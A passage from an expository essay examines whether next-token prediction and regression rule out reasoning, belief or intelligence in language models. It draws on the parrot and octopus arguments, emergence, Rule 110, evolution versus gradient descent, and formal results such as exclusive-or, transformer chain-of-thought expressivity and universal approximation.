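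| Mechanism | Next-token prediction fully explains a model's apparent assertions, so we need not suppose that it believes them. | Only embodied systems can feel pain, and a model produces its output by multiplying arrays of numbers, without a body. |

An argument that mental states are superfluous must show that the mental and non-mental explanations compete, so that accepting one means rejecting the other, and that the non-mental explanation is better.

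Training a model to predict the next token doesn't prevent it from learning to reason. When a model completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" with "mortal", a critic says it isn't reasoning because it only learned to predict the next token. But as with the physics professor's answer, one way to predict how a piece of reasoning ends is to work it out. A model can therefore be predicting the next token and drawing the inference at the same time, much as a person's answer can be explained both by their neurons and by their thoughts.

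A critic could argue that these explanations compete even in people. If the activity of neurons is enough to make my arm move, my wanting a drink seems to play no part in moving it. Some philosophers take this argument seriously, but it counts against human minds as much as artificial ones, so anyone who uses it only against machines has to explain why it doesn't apply to people.

A model that correctly completes the Socrates example may be remembering the sentence rather than drawing the inference. The example has appeared in textbooks for so long that a correct completion is little evidence of inference. An argument with invented names and properties would be a better test. But we can't tell from the training objective whether the model memorised the sentence, because that depends on what training produced.

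Debunkers usually claim that their explanation is better because it is simpler and does without mental states. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues reply that simplicity is a reason to prefer an explanation only when the alternatives are otherwise equally good. "It multiplies matrices" fits any output a model could produce, so it predicts none in particular. In one psychological test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. Children pass if they say that Sally will look in the basket. If a model gives this answer because it can keep track of what other people believe, it should also pass tests that look quite different. The mental explanation can therefore be tested and found wrong, which makes it more informative. Critics do predict that models will fail altered versions of such tests, but that prediction comes from the hypothesis that models match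 superficial patterns, not from next-token prediction, which is compatible with both success and failure.

Now suppose a model writes "I am in pain". A person's report of pain is good evidence because pain normally causes it. A language model has learned from a huge number of such reports, which is enough to explain why it can produce one. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues accept that here the explanation from training plausibly does compete with the mental one. The training explanation is also simpler, and supposing that the model is in pain doesn't change what we would expect it to write.

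The debunking is much stronger against pain than against inference because of what the loss measures. When a text draws a conclusion from premises, a model that gives the conclusion a low probability has a higher loss. Training therefore favours anything in the model that reliably finds the right conclusion, such as a procedure for inference. Texts about pain, by contrast, describe the pain of the people who wrote them. The pretraining loss never compares the model's words about pain with a state of the model itself, so training would reward the same words whether or not the model felt anything. The debunking removes only one piece of evidence, though, so it doesn't show that the model feels nothing, and other evidence could reopen the question.

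Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues draw a similar line between mental states in general. They are willing to credit a model with beliefs in a thin sense, but are far more cautious about consciousness. A belief in this thin sense is an internal state that represents something as being so and influences behaviour as beliefs usually do. They admit that this may leave out much of what human belief involves.

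To rule out a mental state altogether, a critic must show both that models lack some feature and that the mental state requires it. A critic who says that models can't feel pain because they have no bodies is right that they have none, but cognitive scientists still dispute whether pain requires a body.

### Parrots, an octopus and the next token

The best-known critics of language models do offer further premises. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They argued that the text is produced without communicative intent or a model of the world or the reader, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. In their view, readers supply the meaning, as they do with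 any fluent text.

This objection is more serious than "it is only regression" because it identifies what is supposedly missing, a model of the reader. It also gives a reason to distrust the comparison with a pen pal. A system fitted to vast amounts of human writing will write like a person whether or not it has a mind, so its style is poor evidence either way. The objection is weakest where it infers from the training data that the system has no model of the reader. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues point out that a system might learn to represent people's intentions because this helps to predict what they will write. Such representations would also be useful in later training on human preferences. A system could therefore represent its readers, but experiments are needed to establish whether any does.

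Bender and Alexander Koller had published a related thought experiment in 2020, which Goldstein and Levinstein retell in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Two people on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph cable, and a hyperintelligent octopus listens in. It has never seen a tree, but it learns which words tend to go with "tree", and eventually it can imitate one of the islanders quite well. Then one of them invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller think the octopus will be unable to follow the description, because a system that has learned only from the form of language "lacks the ability to connect its utterances to the world".

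The octopus is assumed to be brilliant, so the example can't show that regression is a stupid way to learn. If the example works, it shows that text alone doesn't contain what is needed, so any learner with only text would fail. It would have little bearing on a neural network trained on images or by acting in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein call the objection fragile for this reason.

Goldstein and Levinstein also doubt that the octopus is so badly placed to represent the world. Trees cause people to write about trees, so the octopus has a causal link with trees, though a less direct one than ours. A direct link isn't always necessary. A barometer reading represents a coming storm without causing it or being caused by it, because a fall in air pressure lies behind both. The octopus could also go beyond patterns among words by forming hypotheses about what sort of world would produce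 such messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. Goldstein and Levinstein don't claim this would succeed with the catapult. They say they have no firm judgement about what the octopus could represent, and the example is too thinly described to support one.

The phrase "just next-token prediction" often appears in the same debate, but not everyone who uses it doubts the models' performance. In 2024, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan considered whether language models do more than this and replied that "it is an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". But he rejected the idea that this sets a low limit on what models can do, adding that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model hasn't seen before.

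Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, reject even the description of language models as just next-token predictors. They point out that we could equally call a model "just a number cruncher". We don't, they say, because engineers optimised the arithmetic to predict tokens. But engineers also optimise the same model to answer questions and give advice, so they argue that these functions should count too. They compare two products that found new uses. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children played with it, the manufacturer developed it into a toy by adding colours and moulds. They hold that WD-40, which was made to displace water, is still only a water displacer, because although many people use it as a lubricant, the manufacturer hasn't reformulated it for that purpose. On their view, later training makes language models more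 like Play-Doh.

This argument is about what a model is for, and it does not show how well the model does its job or whether it understands anything. Weizenbaum, for example, built his imitation psychiatrist for conversation, but the program only picked out key words.

Their other argument is that next-token prediction can't explain why models differ in what they can do. Imagine one model trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, but the baseball model can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s and can't tell you how to whisk an egg. They compare describing a model as a next-token predictor to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only units that natural selection acts on. Organisms copy genes, but whole organisms survive or die in their environment, so an account of copying alone leaves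 out much of evolution. Similarly, an account of how a model adds one token after another leaves out the network of relations among tokens that it has learned. A critic could answer that the models' different training data explain the difference without any reference to minds. That is a good reply for questions that the data already answer, but explaining a correct answer to a new question also requires describing what the model learned from its data.

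Goldstein and Levinstein add that the parrot argument would also cast doubt on human thought. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, and accurate beliefs were useful only as a means to that. Representing the world may likewise be a means to predicting text. They then argue from studies of trained networks that language models do represent the world internally. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether models also have beliefs and desires, because it isn't clear that a model's outputs are stable enough to count as pursuing goals.

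The critics have not changed their position as models have improved. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, write that human terms for these "probabilistic automation systems" risk hiding limitations that make them fundamentally different from human cognition. In her encyclopedia article, Bender suggests that language models repeatedly output likely next words, and that the people who test them misread the result as reasoning. On its own this is another redescription, since a system that outputs likely words may also be reasoning. Her stronger point is that claims about capabilities extrapolate from a limited set of test questions, and without a theory of how a system gets its answers, nobody knows how far its success extends. Her opponents can accept this, and Millière and Buckner ask for evidence about internal computations for much the same reason. Bender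 also regards intelligence as an ill-defined concept, so she objects partly to applying the word to these systems at all.

### Premises that would repair the argument

To get from "it performs regression" to "it is not intelligent", a critic has to name something that intelligence requires and show that fitting a neural network to data cannot provide it. There are four main candidates:

- *A formal limit.* Intelligence requires computing something that no neural network can compute, or that gradient descent cannot find. A proof would have to apply to the systems people actually use, including those that write out intermediate steps and use tools.
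- *No knowledge of causes.* Intelligence requires predicting the effects of interventions, and a system fitted to recorded data learns only associations. This is Pearl's premise, and much depends on what the data record.
- *No reach beyond the data.* Intelligence requires coping with unfamiliar situations, and a fitted function is reliable only for inputs similar to its training examples. The critic has to say which inputs count as similar.
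- *No kinship with human learning.* People learn from far less experience, and perhaps by a different kind of process. To reach the conclusion, a critic must add that intelligence requires learning in roughly the human way. Chollet's definition supports this as far as efficiency is concerned, but Block would call it chauvinism to demand the same process.

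## Simple laws and complex brains

None of these four premises says that a neural network is too simple to be intelligent, yet much of the objection's appeal comes from that thought. Multiplying numbers, adding them up and nudging the weights seems too plain a process to produce a mind. Physics supplies a reply:

1. Everything in a brain happens according to a few simple physical laws.
2. Brains are intelligent.
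3. So a system that runs on simple basic rules can be intelligent.
4. So the simplicity of a neural network's mathematics doesn't show that the network is not intelligent.

"Simple" here means short to write down, even if hard to work with. The argument is a valid rebuttal, because one intelligent brain is enough to refute the claim that nothing running on simple rules is intelligent. But it gives no reason to call any other system that runs on simple rules intelligent. Granite obeys the same laws as a brain, and it doesn't think. Like the argument about ions, this one also leaves open the possibility that a model's mathematics restricts what it can compute.

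In *Special Behavior is Built out of Mundane Parts*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that advanced AI could destroy humanity, draw the stronger conclusion that engineers can probably build an intelligent machine eventually, since brains produce intelligence by physical means. They support this with the history of vitalism, the belief that living things depend on something beyond ordinary chemistry. Lord Kelvin, a pioneer of thermodynamics, wrote that the influence of life on matter was "infinitely beyond the range" of any scientific inquiry so far. Yet Friedrich Wöhler had already made urea, a component of urine, by ordinary chemical means in 1828. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some historians think this synthesis contributed little to vitalism's decline. In their view, people who expect intelligence to need profound parts are repeating the vitalists' mistake.

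This history is a good reason not to call something impossible merely because nobody understands it, but it is much weaker evidence about which machine will succeed, or when. For example, stars run on nuclear fusion, but engineers have spent over seventy years trying to build a power station that does.

### Rule 110

Nobody can derive a brain from the laws of physics, but there are much smaller systems in which anyone can watch a simple rule produce complicated behaviour. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change together, step after step, according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell in a row holds a 0 or a 1, and its next value depends only on its present value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, so a table with eight entries specifies the whole rule, and there are 2⁸ = 256 possible tables. The table known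 as Rule 110 amounts to two instructions:

- A 0 becomes 1 if the cell on its right is 1. Otherwise it stays 0.
- A 1 becomes 0 if the cells on both sides are 1. Otherwise it stays 1.

Starting from a single 1 with 0s all around it, the first eight rows are as follows (the dots stand for 0s to the left of the pattern):

```
.......1
......11
.....111
....1101
...11111
..110001
.1110011
11010111
```

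In the step from the third row to the fourth, only the middle of the three 1s has a 1 on both sides, so it becomes 0 and the others stay 1. The 0 just to the left of the group has a 1 on its right, so it becomes 1, which makes the fourth row 1101. After a few hundred rows, the pattern has a regular background with small shapes that drift across it and collide.

Most of the 256 rules produce nothing so interesting, and changing a single entry in the table is enough to spoil this one. If a 0 with a 1 only on its right stayed 0, the starting row would never change. If a 1 with 0s on both sides became 0, every row would contain a single 1, one place further left than in the row before. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects simple rules in general to produce intelligence, but it doesn't weaken the rebuttal, which requires only that some simple rules have rich consequences.

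Matthew Cook published a proof in 2004 that Rule 110 is computationally universal, which means that it can carry out any computation a computer can, given the right starting row. Cook used the drifting shapes as signals. Some represent data and others the program, and their collisions do the processing. The program signals have to repeat endlessly on either side of the data.

The proof shows that an eight-entry table need not limit what a system can compute. If any computer program is intelligent, Rule 110 can carry out the same computation from some starting row. But the proof does not show that any program is intelligent, which Searle would deny, or that a random starting row would compute anything useful. Ordinary computers are universal too, apart from their limited memory, and nobody thinks this makes a laptop intelligent. Cook's construction uses the same rule for every computation,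 so a chess program and a payroll program differ only in their starting rows.

A neural network can perform the same update. Call the left-hand cell p, the cell itself q and the right-hand cell r. The cell's next value is

q + r − max(0, q + r − 1) − max(0, p + q + r − 2)

For three 1s, this gives 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, as the rule requires. The formula uses only weighted sums and two ReLU units, and a network that repeats it in every layer runs the automaton for one step per layer. So a network built from simple operations can still behave in complex ways. This construction doesn't show whether training would find these weights.

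### What the laws leave out

Someone can also know the rules without knowing what they lead to. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that the same basic laws govern all ordinary matter, including our minds and bodies, but denied that anyone could therefore reconstruct the universe from them. He thought that scientists need new concepts and generalisations at each level, from particle physics through chemistry and biology to psychology, and that finding them takes as much inspiration as finding the laws of the level below.

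Anderson's simplest example is ammonia, a molecule with one nitrogen atom and three hydrogen atoms. Chemists describe it as a pyramid with a negative charge at the nitrogen end and a positive charge at the other. This puzzled Anderson as a student, because his professor had just proved from the symmetry of the laws of physics that nothing has such a lopsided charge. The proof applies only to states that do not change with time, but the nitrogen slips through the triangle of hydrogens and back about 30 billion times a second, turning the pyramid inside out. The unchanging state is an equal mixture of the pyramid and its inverted form, and it has no lopsided charge.

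Larger molecules flip more slowly, and some never flip. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, flips at a tenth of the rate. Nobody has observed phosphorus trifluoride flipping at a measurable rate, though in theory it should eventually flip. Sugar molecules have about 40 atoms and never flip, so living things can make sugar that always spirals in the same direction. The laws are symmetric between left and right, yet a large enough molecule can keep one handedness indefinitely. Anderson challenged his readers to predict the flipping of ammonia from quantum mechanics without picturing the molecule as a pyramid, even though no unchanging state of the molecule has that shape.

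His most striking example is superconductivity, the flow of electricity without resistance in some very cold materials. Physicists knew all the laws they needed to explain it thirty years before they did so.

It took thirty years of effort to get from the laws to the behaviour of a cold metal, so nobody should expect to predict the abilities of a large neural network from the equations for its units. This counts equally against critics who dismiss networks as arithmetic and enthusiasts who are sure that more arithmetic will bring intelligence. Anderson thought that working upwards from the parts would usually be nearly impossible, but that taking apart an existing system could be very fruitful. He also warned that there may be no useful parallel between how complexity arises in simple matter and how it arises in living things and cultures.

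Ganguli (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, is more hopeful about the parallel. Physicists have tools for studying billions of interacting particles, and a network has billions of interacting weights. He wants to use those tools to explain how intelligence arises from many unintelligent neurons. He also says that people still barely understand what current AI systems can do and where they fail.

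### Where the complexity comes from

The same physical laws govern a brain and a lump of granite, so the difference must lie in how their matter is arranged. In Rule 110, a programmer can set the arrangement in the starting row. No one did this for brains, and the young Earth contained nothing like a coded description of a brain. Natural selection produced the arrangement in brains. Time alone would not have been enough, since some granite is far older than any brain. Under selection, variants that leave more descendants become more common, and later changes build on earlier ones. Vertebrate brains have been changing in this way for some 500 million years.

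Living things pass on the results mainly in their DNA. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it can hold 2 bits, and the whole genome can hold about 6.2 billion bits. That is about 775 megabytes, slightly more than fits on a compact disc.

Michael Nielsen compares such numbers with the brain's wiring in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. A brain has about 100 trillion connections. If it takes ten numbers to describe each one, a full description needs about 70 quadrillion bits, or roughly eleven million times what the genome can hold. The genome therefore can't list the connections and can only specify general principles by which a brain grows. Scientists dispute how much structure those principles create before learning starts.

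The sequence can hold at most 775 megabytes, and probably holds less, because much of our DNA is repetitive. But DNA needs a living cell to read it, so the sequence is not the entire recipe. A small recipe may also be very hard to find. There are 4 to the power of 3.1 billion possible sequences of this length, and almost none of them would produce an animal.

Nielsen is more interested in what separates us from chimpanzees. The two genomes differ at roughly 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that half of those bits, 125 million, concern the brain. At about 1 bit per letter of English, that is equivalent to about 25 million words, or thirty copies of the King James Bible. He says that perhaps no one person could ever understand that much, but a group of specialists could. That conclusion is shaky, because the length of a text is a poor guide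 to how hard it is to decipher. Nielsen grants that all his figures are rough and that the key to intelligence may lie in the DNA we share with chimpanzees.

Nielsen then asks whether all this could rest on one simple algorithm. As evidence that it could, he describes an experiment from 2000 in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That area developed a map of visual directions that was less orderly than the usual one but clearly similar, and the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. This suggests that different brain areas learn by common principles, but the tests of vision were crude, and Nielsen calls the evidence limited.

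On the other hand, people in all cultures share many specific behaviours, and particular areas of the brain control many of them. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, concluded that intelligence comes from a large collection of very different processes. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote in a passage Nielsen quotes. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, he adds that AI has no unifying principle comparable to Maxwell's equations in electromagnetism, so engineers should build systems from diverse parts. Nielsen is not persuaded, because different brain areas could still develop from common principles, much as planets and comets follow different paths under the same gravity.

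Nielsen ultimately doubts that anyone will ever find a program of up to a thousand lines that produces intelligence, but he recommends that researchers act as though they could, because optimists try more things. Current language models complicate the question. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a teaching program, defines and trains a small language model in about 600 lines, not counting the software libraries it calls. The model's abilities are in its parameters rather than in those lines, and the parameters get most of their content from the training data. A short program can therefore describe how to build something much larger than itself, as a genome does.

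### Evolution and gradient descent

Evolution and training both produce complicated systems by making many small changes and keeping improvements, but they differ in almost every detail.

| | Evolution of brains | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What it optimises | Number of surviving descendants | Loss on the training data |
| How it searches | Random changes in many individuals at once | Calculated changes to all the parameters of one network |
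| How it tests a change | A whole life, with much luck involved | The slope of the loss on a batch of examples |
| What it stores | DNA, from which a brain grows and then learns | The parameters themselves, about 2,000 gigabytes for a trillion of them at 16 bits each |

The last row makes it hard to say what training corresponds to. What a person learns in a lifetime isn't written back into their DNA, but everything a network learns in training is stored in the weights it will use. Training therefore has to accomplish what both evolution and a lifetime of learning do for a person.

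The difference in searching is easiest to see in tiny systems that the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram builds in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* He starts with a grid in which each cell applies one of two simple rules, and sets a goal, such as a pattern that dies out after exactly 30 steps. He then switches the rule in one randomly chosen cell, keeps the change if the result is no further from the goal, and repeats. One run reached the goal after 1,705 changes, 780 of which contributed to the final grid. Wolfram used the same procedure to train such a grid to compute a simple mathematical function, which took 50,000 changes.

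A less wasteful method is to test every possible change and make the best one. In a grid of 100 by 100 cells, each step requires 10,000 tests. Each test runs the whole grid, so one step takes about 100 million cell updates. When Wolfram tried this method on the mathematical function, it quickly got stuck at grids that no single change could improve.

Neural networks don't need to test each change separately because their weights can change by tiny amounts. The effects of tiny changes add up, and calculus gives a rule for the effect of a change that passes through several layers. If one layer doubles a small change and the next triples it, the output changes six times as much. The backpropagation algorithm works backwards from the output and reuses these products, so it finds the slope for every weight with about as much computation as running the network a few times. Testing a billion weights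 one by one would take a billion runs.

Ganguli explains why large networks rarely get stuck during training. A network is trapped only at a point where the loss rises in every direction. If each direction independently had an even chance of going up, this would happen at one point in 1,024 with ten directions, and at about one in 10³⁰¹ with a thousand. Real directions are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that a network with billions of weights will nearly always have some way down until its loss is already low. This helps explain why training reaches a low loss, but not what the resulting function does on new inputs.

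The grids that Wolfram produced by random changes looked messy, and he could find no mechanism in them. The grids he designed for the same functions by ordinary engineering methods were easy to follow but considerably larger. He infers that simple programs already produce a huge variety of complex behaviour, and that training picks out pieces that happen to do what is wanted rather than building mechanisms. He attributes the variety to "computational irreducibility", the property of some processes that no method can predict their outcome faster than running them.

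If Wolfram is right, simplicity and complexity are compatible, and nobody should expect to find a tidy explanation inside a trained network. But his evidence comes from small systems doing small tasks, and there may still be a mechanism that he couldn't see. He also argues that when the goal is itself an irreducible computation, training is unlikely to find a process that gets every step right. One of his miniature language models learned to continue a sine wave but could not continue a more complicated curve that he trained it on.

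Evolution shows that a process can produce intelligence without aiming at it, but not how likely this was. We could only ask the question on a planet where intelligence evolved, so we would observe at least one success even if the odds were tiny. For gradient descent, the odds depend on whether the kinds of function that intelligence needs help a network fit its training data.

### Weather, emergence and resemblance

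A thunderstorm also follows simple laws and is enormously complex, yet nobody thinks it is intelligent. Critics can rightly use this example to show that complexity isn't enough for intelligence. A defender of networks can reply that storms have never been kept or discarded according to how well they solved a problem, whereas brains and trained networks both have a history of that kind. But such a history isn't sufficient either, because moss has been under selection as long as our own ancestors have, and spam filters have been trained too.

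Defenders often fill this gap with the word "emergence", which means that a whole system has properties its parts do not have singly. Yudkowsky attacked the habit in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He accepts that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms, because a detailed theory comes with that statement. He objects when people say that intelligence is "an emergent phenomenon" and stop there, as if they had explained it. He argues that everything larger than a quark is emergent in the usual sense, so calling something emergent gives us no predictions. As a test, he suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether the meaning changes.

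*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, a response on the forum LessWrong, answers that it does, because calling consciousness an emergent phenomenon, rather than just a phenomenon, implies that it arises from interactions among simpler things that lack it. This is correct, and it rules out some views, such as that each neuron is slightly conscious. But it only identifies the kind of explanation to look for. The V that two ReLU units make together is emergent, and one line of arithmetic explains it completely, whereas superconductivity was emergent throughout the thirty years in which physicists could not explain it. The claim that intelligence emerges from large networks similarly leaves intelligence unexplained until someone can say which networks, trained on what, will have which abilities.

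Yudkowsky made a related complaint about likeness to brains in two posts from 2008. He wrote in *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* that things that share one property need not share another. *Failure by Analogy* compares people who expect a network to think because it resembles a brain with an alchemist who coats lead in lemon glaze because gold is yellow. Early inventors gave their flying machines flapping wings, but the machines did not fly. He suggests that brains may perform well because of cumulative selection, not because they are made of neurons.

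The economist Robin Hanson replied in the comments that similarities are useful evidence, and that a similarity that looks superficial to one person may reflect a shared causal structure that another person understands. A much later commenter quoted Yudkowsky's remark that one might as well build a computer in the shape of a little person as build a neural network and expect it to think, and said the remark "has aged poorly". It has aged poorly as a forecast, but its logical point still holds, because today's networks owe their abilities to training on vast amounts of data. A network of the same design with random weights looks just as much like a brain and can do nothing useful. This criticism doesn't apply to the argument from physical law when people use it only as a rebuttal, but anyone who says that a network will be intelligent because brains are simple too is reasoning like the alchemist.

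### Do minds defy mathematical models?

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody can build a machine with human-level intelligence, because the brain is a complex system. Their argument is roughly that engineers would have to emulate the brain in software, which requires predicting its behaviour, and mathematics cannot predict the behaviour of complex systems. They argue that a complex system's behaviour depends on its long history and not just on the last step or two, that averaging over time or space loses essential information, and that the errors of any approximate model grow exponentially.

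Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, disputes both the need for emulation and the claim about mathematics. Emulating a brain means copying in detail how it works, but a machine could match human abilities by working differently. It would not have to match any particular person either, because people's abilities vary. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, and Rapaport asks why having fewer serious accidents than human drivers wouldn't be enough. People also act on incomplete models of the world, and a complete one would overwhelm them with detail.

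The growth of errors matters less when the aim isn't exact prediction. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain on a certain afternoon next month, but it can produce realistic storms. Similarly, a machine might hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what a given person would have said. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a network that replies appropriately throughout any conversation. Rapaport remarked in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably already replied this way. But he doesn't think it understands what it says, and he expects human-level AI to need explicitly programmed reasoning as well as deep learning.

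Evolution also poses a problem for their argument. Natural selection produced brains without a mathematical model of the brain, so building an intelligent system can't always require a model that predicts its behavior. Engineers who train a neural network don't have such a model either. They specify a loss and a training procedure, and usually learn what the network can do by testing it.

Rapaport separates the claim that no known mathematical method can model complex systems from the claim that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but mostly give evidence for the first. They concede that mathematicians will discover new kinds of model, but cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that a large enough advance is impossible. They compare their thesis to Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to decide,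 for every program and input, whether the run will ever end. Turing showed that such a program would lead to a contradiction, but Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of that kind.

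## What mathematical results say about capability

Turing proved that no computer program can solve the halting problem. His proof covers a precisely defined class of systems and a precisely defined task. Mathematicians have since proved similar limits on neural networks and on learning from data, as well as results about what such systems can do. None of these limits is specific to regression, because some cover only a few of the functions that people fit to data and others cover every possible learner, including people.

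Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, sorts well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit each would need. A critic can claim that:

- no program of any kind could produce human-level language, as Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem implies;
- a program could do it, but only by running for an impossibly long time;
- no setting of a language model's weights would do it;
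- suitable weights exist, but training on a feasible amount of data won't find them.

A critic can also deny that human language is a computational process, in which case no theorem about computation will settle the matter. Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many of the arguments reduce to the claim about training. He includes Pearl's, because Pearl doesn't argue that a network can't contain a causal model.

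### Exclusive-or

The best-known limit on what a network can represent concerns the perceptron, a design from the 1950s. In its simplest form, it is a single unit that outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, is above 0, and outputs 0 otherwise. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that devices of this type cannot compute certain functions. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

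Suppose that a unit with weights u and v and constant c could compute it. Then four conditions must hold:

- inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so c ≤ 0;
- inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so u + c > 0;
- inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so v + c > 0;
- inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so u + v + c ≤ 0.

Adding the first and last conditions gives u + v + 2c ≤ 0, but adding the middle two gives u + v + 2c > 0. No weights can satisfy both, so no amount of data or training would help.

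A hidden layer with two ReLU units is enough to remove the limit. For inputs a and b, let

h₁ = max(0, a + b), h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

If both inputs are 0, both units give 0 and the output is 0. If one input is 1, the units give 1 and 0, and the output is 1. If both are 1, the units give 2 and 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

Minsky and Papert also wrote that they expected the study of multilayer perceptrons to be sterile. They presented this as an intuitive judgement, and it has held up much less well than the theorem.

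Guerzhoy gives a more recent example of a limit that applies to one design but not another. An n-gram model predicts the next word from a fixed number of preceding words, based on how often each sequence occurs. It cannot add two integers of arbitrary length, because when the integers are long enough, some of the digits it needs fall outside its window. A transformer doesn't have this particular limit because it can draw on its whole input. Guerzhoy reads the "stochastic parrots" argument as treating language models like n-gram models. He adds that in 2020 Bender and Koller thought that neither GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, nor any other system trained only on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums.

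### Transformers and written working

Transformers have their own limit, set by their fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives every position in the text a weighted average of information from earlier positions. Attention does this for all positions at once, so the number of consecutive stages doesn't grow with the length of the text.

A person can track a ball hidden under one of five cups through a long list of swaps by remembering only its current position, but has to follow the swaps one at a time. A transformer that answers immediately goes through the same number of processing stages whether there are ten swaps or ten million.

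*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) makes this exact. It starts from an earlier proof that a transformer which answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Circuits of threshold units, much like the perceptron's, can solve these problems with a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that TC⁰ excludes both the cups problem and the problem of working out whether a map of one-way streets allows a journey from one place to another.

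A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer. In the cups problem, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of these steps.

| Steps, for an input of length n | Roughly, for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰, so probably not the cups |
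| Proportional to log n | 10 | Slightly more at best, and probably not the street map |
| Proportional to n | 1,000 | The cups, and anything else that a machine with a fixed number of states can do |
| Proportional to n² | 1,000,000 | The street map |
| Up to any fixed power of n | No single figure | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of n |

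The proof builds a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token in the chain records one step of the machine. To find the symbol at a given place on the tape, the transformer finds the last step that wrote there. This requires matching numbers exactly, which is awkward because averaging produces fractions with different denominators. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore store each number as a pair of fractions, so 3 might be stored as (3/10, 1/10) or (3/20, 1/20). These pairs point in the same direction, so they become identical when the network rescales them to a standard length, as transformers routinely do.

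These results depend on several assumptions:

- The limits for short chains depend on unproved but widely held conjectures that certain classes of problem differ.
- The transformer stores its numbers with a precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.
- The constructions use an idealised attention, which gives equal weight to the positions it selects and none to the rest. They also need two small changes to the standard design, one to the rescaling and one that stops a position from attending to itself.

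The limit on immediate answers concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it may matter little for the lengths people use. A network could combine neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on, instead of following the swaps in order. That takes 10 rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for about a million. If each round needed a few layers, a network with a hundred layers could in principle follow millions of swaps without writing out intermediate steps.

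The results for long chains are equally theoretical. They show that suitable weights exist but not that training finds them, and Merrill and Sabharwal note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical. Still, the results refute the claim that predicting one token at a time restricts a model to problems it could solve without intermediate steps.

### Universal approximation

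Enthusiasts for neural networks have a favourite theorem too, the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any tolerance greater than zero, some network with a single hidden layer of ReLU units stays within that tolerance of the function over the whole range. George Cybenko published a version for S-shaped units in 1989, and others soon extended it to any continuous activation function that isn't a polynomial.

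It is easy to see why the theorem is true for one input. A ReLU network can approximate a curve by joining short straight pieces end to end, using about one unit for each piece. Ten units are enough to stay within 0.0025 of x² between 0 and 1, and doubling the number of pieces cuts the largest error to a quarter.

The theorem proves little about intelligence because much simpler methods have the same property. Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded interval. A lookup table can too, if it divides the interval into small enough cells and stores one value for each. For images with 784 pixels and ten levels of brightness per pixel, such a table would have 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. The theorem sets no practical limit on the number of hidden units, so the networks it allows for could be just as large.

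The theorem also gives no method for finding the weights. To build the approximation of x², we already had to know that the function was x². A learner has only a finite set of examples, and infinitely many continuous functions pass through them. The theorem applies equally to all of them, so it gives no reason to expect that training will produce the right one.

The theorem does provide an answer to critics who claim that neural networks in general cannot represent some mechanism. Guerzhoy uses it this way when critics complain that language models don't contain a model of the world. He takes the complaint to be about learning, because a large enough network could represent such a model.

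### No free lunch

David Wolpert published well-known versions of the "no free lunch" theorems about learning in the 1990s. They show that, averaged over every possible problem, no learner does better on unseen cases than any other.

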